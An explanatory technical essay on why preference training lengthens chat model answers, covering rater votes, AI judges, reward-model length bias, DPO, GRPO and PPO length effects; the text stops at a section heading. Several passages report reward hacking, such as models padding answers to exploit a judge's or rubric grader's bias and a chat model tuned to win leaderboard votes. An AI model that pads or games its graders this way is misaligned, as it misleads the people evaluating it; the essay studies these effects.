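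In the French votes, bold text seemed to help most on first impression. It was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds in those with two or more. These estimates were adjusted for other formatting but not for length. In a model that included length, the association between length and winning fell only from 10.9% in single-question conversations to 7.7% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps length is less superficial than bold text, or perhaps people who continue a conversation differ from those who vote after one answer.

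The association with bold text was strongest for questions about politics and government, at 63.7%, compared with 22.3% across all topics. Political answers are hard to check, so raters might rely more on presentation when judging them. However, the estimates for individual topics are rough, and the analysis wasn't designed to test this explanation.

Padding may have failed in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues because the raters read carefully. The researchers required raters to justify every choice in writing and warned that careless work would be rejected. Someone who has to explain a choice will probably notice that the extra paragraph repeats the one before it. Confirming this would require showing the same pairs to raters in a hurry.

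### Rating an answer and using it

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations that its trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. The trainers did not need any of these answers themselves, so they had no reason to mind if the useful part came in the fourth paragraph.

If this were the whole explanation, people should care much less about length when they judge answers to their own questions. Scale AI's service comes close to testing this, because its users vote in the middle of conversations they started themselves, and the winning answer stays in the conversation. They still chose the longer answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA also write their own prompts, although many of them may be there to try out the models rather than to get an answer they need.

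Someone might pick the longer answer in every comparison and still get tired of a model that writes at that length all day. A vote records only which of two answers a person liked better at that moment, not whether they wished both were half as long.

Bharadwaj and colleagues paid raters a flat dollar per submission, so every extra line to read lowered their hourly wage. This gave raters a reason to dislike long answers regardless of quality, and may explain some of the preference for short ones. Paying by the hour would remove that reason. The developer therefore partly decides how much reading time affects ratings, through how it pays raters and what it tells them to look for. These studies didn't vary the pay or the instructions, and the size of the effect is unknown.

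### A model tuned for votes

Developers have a reason to exploit such preferences, because a high place on a leaderboard is good publicity. In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. The blogger Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, quotes Meta's claim that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it in second place. The version people could download was a different model, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

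LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clear that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", and announced that it was changing its rules.

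Longer answers alone don't explain why Meta climbed 30 places. Style control moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had accounted for its whole advantage, the correction should have dropped it much nearer to 32nd. Ranks exaggerate the gap, since The Decoder notes that scores on the leaderboard often differ only marginally. Even so, voters must have liked something else about the experimental version, perhaps its chatty tone, which style control doesn't measure, or the quality of its answers.

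The episode shows that a company can tune a model for the people who vote and that longer answers are one result, but not how much each change contributed.

### Whether AI judges share the preference

When a language model replaces the human raters, the length of answers may depend on that model's preferences instead. The common view that AI judges favor long answers too much rests largely on AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The test reports how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's answer.

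Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easy it was to manipulate the result. They told models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. They then applied a regression much like the one that LMSYS later used for style control:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + question term)

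The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. The question term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The researchers fit the equation to the judge's choices, then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
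|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

With a one-line instruction to give more detail, GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat its normal ones 64.3% of the time. The correction removed most of that advantage but less of Claude 2.1's, perhaps because the extra detail improved some of Claude's answers.

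The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena votes also favour length, so this suggests the AI judge favoured it even more than people did. The comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at individual answers instead of whole models. They compared six AI judges with people on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and a separate set of 2,780 answers that people had scored one at a time. On both sets, all six judges favored longer answers less than people did. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval, showed the same pattern. The judges may still have favored long answers, since the analysis only measured their preference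 relative to people's. The researchers found no significant difference on technical questions, but they had fewer of those.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges of altered answers, including padded ones. The models generally favoured the altered answers more than people did, and they differed most from people on length and vagueness.

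The three results may be consistent if people are better than AI judges at telling useful detail from padding. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains more useful content, and people give more credit for that than AI judges do. The extra words in the altered pairs add little, and people mark them down more readily. The answers in AlpacaEval probably contained a lot of padding, because some developers were tuning their models to score well on it. The models that fell furthest in the rankings after the correction were open models trained with RLHF, which is what Dubois and colleagues would expect if those models had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

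## How reward models turn a mild taste for length into long answers

Raters slightly favoured longer answers in the Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA votes, but training on preferences like these can double the length of a model's answers. The reward model first learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training then shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers, which lengthens its answers much more than the raters' odds of choosing a longer one would suggest.

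### Why comparisons can't separate length from content

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers about the minimum wage. In each pair, one answer covers both jobs and prices in 200 tokens, and the other covers only jobs in 100. Raters usually prefer the first. One reward model could give a point for each effect covered, and another could give a point for every 100 tokens. Both score the longer answer one point higher, so they predict the same choices and training penalizes them equally. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't change this. The models' scores differ only on answers the raters never saw, such as 400 tokens about jobs alone, which gets one point from the first model and four from the second.

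Real preference data include some short, full answers and some long, empty ones, which help a reward model tell length from content. But length is much easier to learn than content because it works the same way on every topic, whereas noticing that an answer has left out prices takes some knowledge of economics. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounder, meaning something that varies with quality and so is mistaken for it.

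*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed early evidence, tracking reward models through several passes over their training data. On most pairs, the models ended up giving the preferred and rejected answers nearly equal scores, so they had learned little from those pairs. When they scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred answer. A small number of pairs that are easy to judge by length may therefore have shaped how the models scored all the others.

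The WebGPT dataset contains human ratings of answers to general questions. Always picking the longer answer would match the raters' choice in 55.7% of pairs, only slightly better than chance. The reward model matched their choice in 61.5% of pairs. But when it scored eight answers to the same question, its scores were strongly correlated with length, at 0.72 on average.

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that the reward model rewards length itself, since longer answers may score well because of their content. *RATE* (2024) tries to isolate the effect by having a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute, such as length, and then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites, so that side effects such as corrected typos appear in both. The results suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of cruder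 methods. That seems too strong in general, because Bharadwaj and colleagues took a similar precaution and still found that reward models favoured padding. The dispute matters less for the length of the finished model's answers than one might expect, because the correlation pushes training toward longer answers whatever its cause.

### From a small slope to a long answer

Suppose an answer that is 100 tokens longer than the other wins 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, so each extra token adds about 0.002 to the score. Suppose also that the reference model's answers average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 80.

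The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). At β = 0.1, an extra 100 tokens multiplies an answer's odds by exp(2), or 7.4. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is exp(4), or 55. Very long answers are rare to begin with, however, so the new average depends on how quickly they become rarer. If the reference lengths follow a normal distribution, the policy's probability of writing an answer of length L is proportional to:

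exp(−(L − μ)² / (2σ²)) · exp(b · L / β)

Here μ is the reference model's average length, σ is the standard deviation and b is the reward per token. Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a higher average:

new average = μ + b · σ² / β

In the example, b · σ² is 0.002 × 6,400, or 12.8. Dividing this by β gives the number of tokens that training adds. The last column below shows the reward model's predicted chance that a rater would prefer an answer of the new average length over a 200-token answer.

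| β | New average length | Chance of beating a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 328 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 456 | 63% |

At β = 0.05 the answers more than double in length, although the reward model predicts that more than a third of raters would still choose the short version. The preference for length is no stronger than before, since each token still adds 0.002 to the reward. Training lengthens the answers until the KL penalty for moving further cancels that gain.

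The values of b and β affect length only through their ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The spread of the reference lengths matters too, because training can only make answers more or less likely than they were under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the same reward that adds 128 tokens when the standard deviation is 80 would add 32 if it were 40, and a reference model that always wrote exactly 200 tokens would stay at 200.

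Both assumptions break down as answers get longer. Real lengths can't be negative, and they often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. If the tail is long enough, the exponential grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the formula gives no finite average and only the developer's limit on answer length stops the growth. Even with a normal distribution, only about one in 1,500 of the reference model's answers would be longer than 456 tokens, so the reward model was probably trained on few answers that long.

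A constant reward per token is also unrealistic. In the French votes, extra length helped short answers far more than long ones. A reward model that learned this pattern would add fewer points for each additional sentence than for the one before, so answers would stop growing sooner.

A more general result needs neither assumption. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why chat models agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but their theorem applies to any bounded trait that one can measure in an answer. In this notation:

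change in the average = Cov(trait, exp(r / β)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. When β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the right-hand side is close to Cov(trait, r) / β. For length, that again equals b · σ² / β, where b is now the slope of the best-fitting line for reward against length.

The covariance is the same whether the reward model favors length itself or content that takes more words. Answers would get longer even if the reward model ignored length but favored fuller answers, as long as those were usually longer. Only the usefulness of the extra tokens would differ. Shapira and colleagues also conclude that this kind of optimization can amplify a bias but can't create one, so the bias must already be in the reward. Their result applies to the ideal solution, and a particular algorithm could still add its own effect.

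### Length and reward in three datasets

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. The WebGPT preferences came from human raters, and the Stack preferences came from Stack Exchange upvotes on technical questions. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse, so no one had to compare them.

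To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared each group's average reward before and after training with PPO. Any rise within a group couldn't come from length, and they attributed the rest of the gain to the shift towards longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
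| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain from longer answers | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 98% estimate for WebGPT is shaky because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as heavy, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was still 85%. The figure for Stack may be lower partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO.

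The calculation treats everything that comes with length, including useful detail, as part of the effect of length. One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote a long paragraph that added discomfort, safety concerns, personal habit and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Some of this is relevant and some is filler, and the calculation doesn't show which part earned the reward.

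The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The formula gives the highest reward to answers that hit a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As the table shows, policies trained on this formula beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. On WebGPT, their answers averaged 118 tokens. The learned reward led to answers nearly twice as long, at 230 tokens, and a win rate two percentage points higher.

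The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the win rates from length-only training. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than length-only training but won far less often. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also made answers longer on both datasets and lowered the win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. A length-only reward can therefore improve answers somewhat, so a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned what makes an answer helpful.

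### Tracing the growth to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues also changed one part of the process at a time to see which was responsible for the longer answers. In PPO, they tried a heavier KL penalty, a direct penalty for length, a rescaled reward, and leaving long answers out of the updates. Several of these runs failed to improve the reward. Models from the successful runs usually gave shorter answers than standard PPO models, but always longer ones than the SFT model.

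The heavier KL penalty allows a rough check of the formula above, which predicts that raising β from 0.04 to 0.12 will cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it barely changed, from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The length limit may explain the Stack result, and short training runs may have stopped before reaching the ideal policy. The formula explains why a small slope can matter so much, but it doesn't reliably predict the length of a real model's answers.

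The penalty can greatly affect length, though. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, its summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.05 and 220 tokens with no penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

Changing the preference data had a larger effect in one case. The researchers removed pairs from the Stack data until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. With the objective and algorithm unchanged, PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 before PPO. The judges preferred these answers to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time.

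Balancing the data worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model agreed with raters only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62 even with balanced data, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. A reward model can still rely on length when long and short answers win equally often, if the pairs it finds easiest are the ones where the longer answer won.

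A smaller experiment in the same paper is perhaps the clearest evidence on whether the objective or the data makes answers longer. The researchers trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer, and this model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3. PPO with that reward model did not make answers longer.

Shen and colleagues also located the problem in the reward model, and tried to capture the preference for length in a separate model. They trained a large reward model together with a much smaller one and combined their outputs to predict the raters' choices. The small model received text with random noise added, so it could learn little beyond simple patterns such as length. This reduced the training pressure on the large model to learn the same patterns. After training, they discarded the small model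 and used only the large one for PPO.

PPO made the answers of a model called Alpaca 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the new reward model, whose answers human judges preferred slightly more often. But on the same preference data, an ordinary reward model lengthened the answers of two other starting models by only 2% and 7%. The increase therefore depends on the starting model as well as the ratings, as expected if it depends on which long answers that model already writes.

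### Newer reward models that penalize length

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their data, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one, both under 200 words on average, and then rewrote the correct answer to be two to three times as long. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often at either length.

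The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after a correction the researchers devised. The last column comes from a separate test on ordinary chat prompts. It gives the average correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to the same prompt, before any correction.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Short, corrected | Long correct answer | Long, corrected | Correlation on chat prompts |
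|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.13 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy on long correct answers shows only that it gave longer text higher scores. The four newer models had the opposite problem, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct answer was long because they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Some of that drop may be a fair response to clumsy rewriting, but a reward model meant to judge mathematics should still score the correct answer higher.

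The correction works inside the reward model. Before computing a score, the model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over long correct answers, did the same for short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every answer's list:

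h_new = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far an answer lies along the direction p. After the subtraction, two answers that differ only along p get the same score. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model or deciding in advance whether it rewards or penalizes length.

On long correct answers, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI's model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, with almost no change on short ones. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically reliable. Without the preference for length, DeBERTa fell to slightly below chance on both kinds of answer, because it had few other signals to use. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3%.

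Three of the four newer models gave slightly higher scores to longer chat answers, although all four gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. Some difference is reasonable, because a longer chat answer may cover something extra, while a full mathematical solution gains little from more words. But any description of a reward model as biased for or against length needs to specify the kind of question. For chat, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to other chat prompts, and removing it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04.

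### Growth with current reward models

A reward model that only slightly favors length can still make a chat model's answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-8B with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with answer length on chat prompts. Qwen3-8B's average answer on a set of difficult chat prompts grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The KL weight was only 0.001, so the penalty for drifting from the original model was very weak.

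Some of the extra length may have been useful, because the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 50.2 to 53.5. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also doubled the length of its answers on the difficult prompts, but its corrected score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Li and colleagues blame the reward model's bias towards length. But they trained with GRPO, and the experiment doesn't separate the reward model's effect from any effect of that algorithm.

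Commercial developers have run into the same problem. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, says that answers could quickly get longer during RLHF. The company added a reward for shorter answers to prevent this.

Answers don't always grow that much. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training against a reward model on chat prompts raised the average length of AlpacaEval answers from 668 tokens to only 729. Training with a reward model on mathematics prompts cut it to 400. The choice of training prompts alone could determine whether chat answers became longer or shorter.

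A reward can also favour length when its criteria never mention it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, such as a particular fact, but did no better or worse on those that required something to be absent. The researchers didn't test whether the criteria caused the growth, but when a list awards points for including things and none for brevity, the model has an incentive to add material that might score.

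## Length effects of the training algorithms themselves

The ideal policy can only amplify a preference for length that is already in the reward, but a training algorithm could introduce one. DPO, GRPO and PPO all process an answer token by token, so the answer's length affects their calculations even if the raters didn't care about it.

### How DPO adds up tokens

DPO trains without a separate reward model, but its formula implies a reward for every answer. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm turns that implicit reward into a sum over tokens:

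implicit reward = β · Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

DPO trains the model to make this sum larger for the winner of each pair than for the loser. If training makes every token in an answer 1% more likely, each token adds about 0.01 to the sum. After multiplying by β = 0.1, the gain is about 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.4 for a 400-token answer.

Small changes in when the model stops have a similar effect. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens, and training cuts that chance to 0.5%. A 400-token answer contains 399 decisions to continue, each slightly more likely than before, and one decision to stop, which is half as likely. Its sum of log-probability ratios rises by 1.3, while the sum for a 100-token answer falls by 0.2. At β = 0.1, the two implicit rewards differ by only 0.15, which corresponds to a 54% chance that a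 rater prefers the 400-token answer, but the trained model's answers now average 200 tokens. A slight preference in the data could therefore double the length of a model's answers without any flaw in the algorithm.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO gives a longer winner an inflated reward and too much influence on training, and gives a shorter winner too little of both. But an inflated reward should reduce a pair's influence, because the policy already predicts the rater's choice, although a longer answer also has more tokens to update. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined 1,000 pairs and found that DPO's loss was larger when the winner was longer. The policy was therefore predicting those choices badly, which is hard to reconcile with an inflated reward. DPO's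 sum over tokens may magnify changes in both directions. If training has made the tokens of both answers less likely, a longer winner falls further behind and has more influence on training.

### Doubled length from nearly balanced data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations with an assistant and one for summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After training, the model's responses were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer responses.

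This seems to show that the algorithm adds length of its own, but the small gap in the data could be enough. If the differences in reward are small and the rated answers resemble the reference model's, the ideal policy follows a simple rule:

growth in average length ≈ (average winner length − average loser length) / β

The length gap between winners and losers is then roughly the covariance of length and reward, and dividing it by β gives the growth in length. For the conversations, a gap of 3.9 tokens would add 39 tokens at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05, which would double the length. For the summaries, a gap of 2.7 tokens would add 27 or 54 tokens to answers of about 36 tokens. Park and colleagues used both of these β values and 0.5, so their data were not balanced enough to rule out this explanation.

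Park and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with length. The two were barely related among answers in the original data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward among answers the trained policy wrote. They conclude that the policy exploits the implicit reward on answers unlike those in the data. Some of the difference may arise because a slight preference for length is easier to detect when the answers vary more in length.

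DPO's implicit reward can be unreliable for scoring new answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used it to choose preferred and rejected answers for another round of training. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

### Corrections to DPO

Park and colleagues added a cost of α per token to the training objective. After the usual rearrangement, DPO's prediction becomes:

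P(winner preferred) = sigmoid(difference in implicit reward + α · difference in length)

Both differences are the winner's value minus the loser's. The formula credits the longer answer to account for the part of the rater's choice that length explains, so the policy doesn't have to. With α at 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred before training has changed the policy. A winner that is 100 tokens shorter has a 27% chance, so training changes the policy more on that pair.

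The corrected models' answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. Among models with equally long answers, the corrected ones had win rates nearly 20% higher than the ordinary ones on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries. The ordinary models needed a large β to keep their answers short, and the large β also limited other improvements. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour longer ones, so the comparison at equal length is the most useful.

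A penalty like this shortens answers whatever made them long, so its success doesn't show that the algorithm made them long. Changing how tokens count toward the training loss is a more direct test. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum and drops the reference model. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, keeps the sum but draws the same number of tokens at random from each answer. If the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, it uses 100 from each.

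The table gives average answer lengths in tokens from their experiments. They trained Tulu2 and Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which the preferred answers tend to be longer. They trained Pythia on the same kind of conversation data that Park and colleagues used.

| Training | Tulu2-13B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 421 | – |
| DPO | 372 | 422 | 250 |
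| DPO with a length penalty | 250 | 377 | 246 |
| SimPO | 336 | 375 | 15 |
| SamPO | 339 | 375 | 113 |

DPO added 110 tokens to Tulu2's answers. SamPO, which evens out the token counts, added 77, or 30% less. Another version, which averaged over tokens and then rescaled the result, added 21, about 80% less. The share of the growth that comes from summing over tokens therefore depends heavily on which alternative one treats as neutral. DPO didn't lengthen Llama 3's answers, perhaps because Meta had already put that model through preference tuning.

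The Pythia results are harder to interpret. For four of the methods that Lu and colleagues tested, including two not in the table, answers averaged between 246 and 254 tokens, so a limit on answer length may have cut them off. SimPO made answers too short. In one example, the model trained with SimPO answered only "Sure!", while the preferred answer offered to provide some links.

Lu and colleagues also trained Tulu2 on two subsets of the same dataset, each with 27,000 pairs. The winning answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. DPO's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 with longer winners and 40.6 with shorter ones. SamPO scored 49.7 with shorter winners, so DPO's way of counting tokens probably caused most of the drop. The researchers didn't report these models' answer lengths, which would have tested the effect on length directly.

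Some developers now routinely average over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report from November, describes a version of DPO that divides each answer's sum by its length in tokens and sets β to 5. Each token in a 100-token answer has a weight of 0.05, as in ordinary DPO with β at 0.05. In a 400-token answer the weight is 0.0125, so averaging effectively gives longer answers a smaller β and lets their probabilities change more. Averaging can be a drawback. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tried normalizing for length in another variant of DPO, and performance on two chat benchmarks fell significantly.

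### GRPO's division by length

The original GRPO formula divides each answer's training signal by the number of tokens in the answer. A penalty of 1 works out to 0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.0025 per token in a 400-token answer. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less per token than short bad ones.

Among good answers, dividing by length instead favours short ones, because a reward of 1 reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on correct answers would therefore favour brevity, while training only on incorrect ones would favour length. When training uses both, the net effect depends on how often the model is right.

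In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the formula caused some of the growth in answer length during training. Researchers had often taken that growth as a sign that a model was learning to reason. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with the original formula and with Dr. GRPO, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers got longer as rewards rose with both versions. With the original formula, they kept getting longer even after the improvement in reward had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO the growth levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on benchmarks were also much shorter. The original formula therefore accounts for some of the growth, but not all of it, since answers also got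 longer with Dr. GRPO. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the correction makes the training updates noisier.

Newer results suggest that the size of the effect varies. *R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths on 100 school mathematics problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295, or about 5%. The direction of the change fits the theory, but the sample was small and the run was short.

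*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the original formula with one that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. On a Qwen base model, the original formula made wrong answers much longer than correct ones. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning from a stronger model's examples. At the start, the base model's answers to the same problem varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 110% of the average against 45% for the other model, so dividing by length gave the base model's answers much more uneven weights.

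In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that the division matters little in GRPO, because good and bad answers roughly balance in each update. They found a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, which also averages over an answer's tokens. When they trained the same model with each algorithm, changing only the loss function, its answers became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Both algorithms ignore updates that would change the policy too much, but GSPO ignores whole answers at a time and, in practice, ignores more bad answers than good ones. Good answers therefore dominate the updates, and among those the division favours short ones.

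The training data can reverse an algorithm's effect on answer length. GSPO shortened answers when trained on one set of problems, but lengthened them when the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning. A routine setting, the number of updates made from each batch of answers, can also change the direction. In a preliminary run by Nohara and colleagues, answers got shorter with several updates per batch and longer with only one.

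GRPO can also make answers very short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to skip its reasoning and give terse answers.

### Long reasoning and long answers

Most of these GRPO experiments mainly measured the length of the model's reasoning, which chat services often hide or collapse, rather than the length of the answer users read. Liu, Yin and colleagues prompted one of their models to put its reasoning in one marked block and its final answer in another. In one of their datasets, every correct answer is a single whole number, so nearly all the text that grows or shrinks is reasoning. A user who sees only the final answer might not notice a change of several thousand tokens. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics prompts made chat answers shorter.

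Even a model's reasoning doesn't always get longer with training. After Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, its average output on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. On MATH500, an easier set, it rose from 3,994 to 5,006.

Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length in their chat experiment. This result is more relevant because they turned off the separate reasoning, so the extra tokens were in the answers users would read. The GRPO formula in their paper sums over the tokens without dividing by the answer's length, so the division can't explain the doubling if their code follows the formula. The reward model's slight bias toward longer answers is a more likely cause.

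### The KL penalty in PPO

In PPO-style RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is also a sum over tokens. Each token adds zero or more to it on average, so longer answers tend to get a larger penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could prevent a model from learning to reason at length, and adds a reward for longer output to compensate.

The penalty can be as large as a reward model's preference for length. If the policy and reference model differ by an average of 0.02 per token, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.002 per token, which would exactly cancel the per-token reward in the earlier example.

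The penalty for diverging from the reference model is zero when the policy is identical to it, however long its answers are. The formula for the ideal policy includes this penalty, so it limits growth in length without making answers shorter than they originally were. In a real training run it might shorten them, because a policy that has diverged for other reasons can reduce its penalty by ending answers sooner.

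PPO's standard formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked did. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses PPO with this division. The effect on answer length depends on λ, a setting that controls how far credit for the final score spreads back to earlier tokens. With λ below 1, PPO favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. With λ at 1, it may favour shorter answers whether or not they are correct.

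### Training without a length bias in the data

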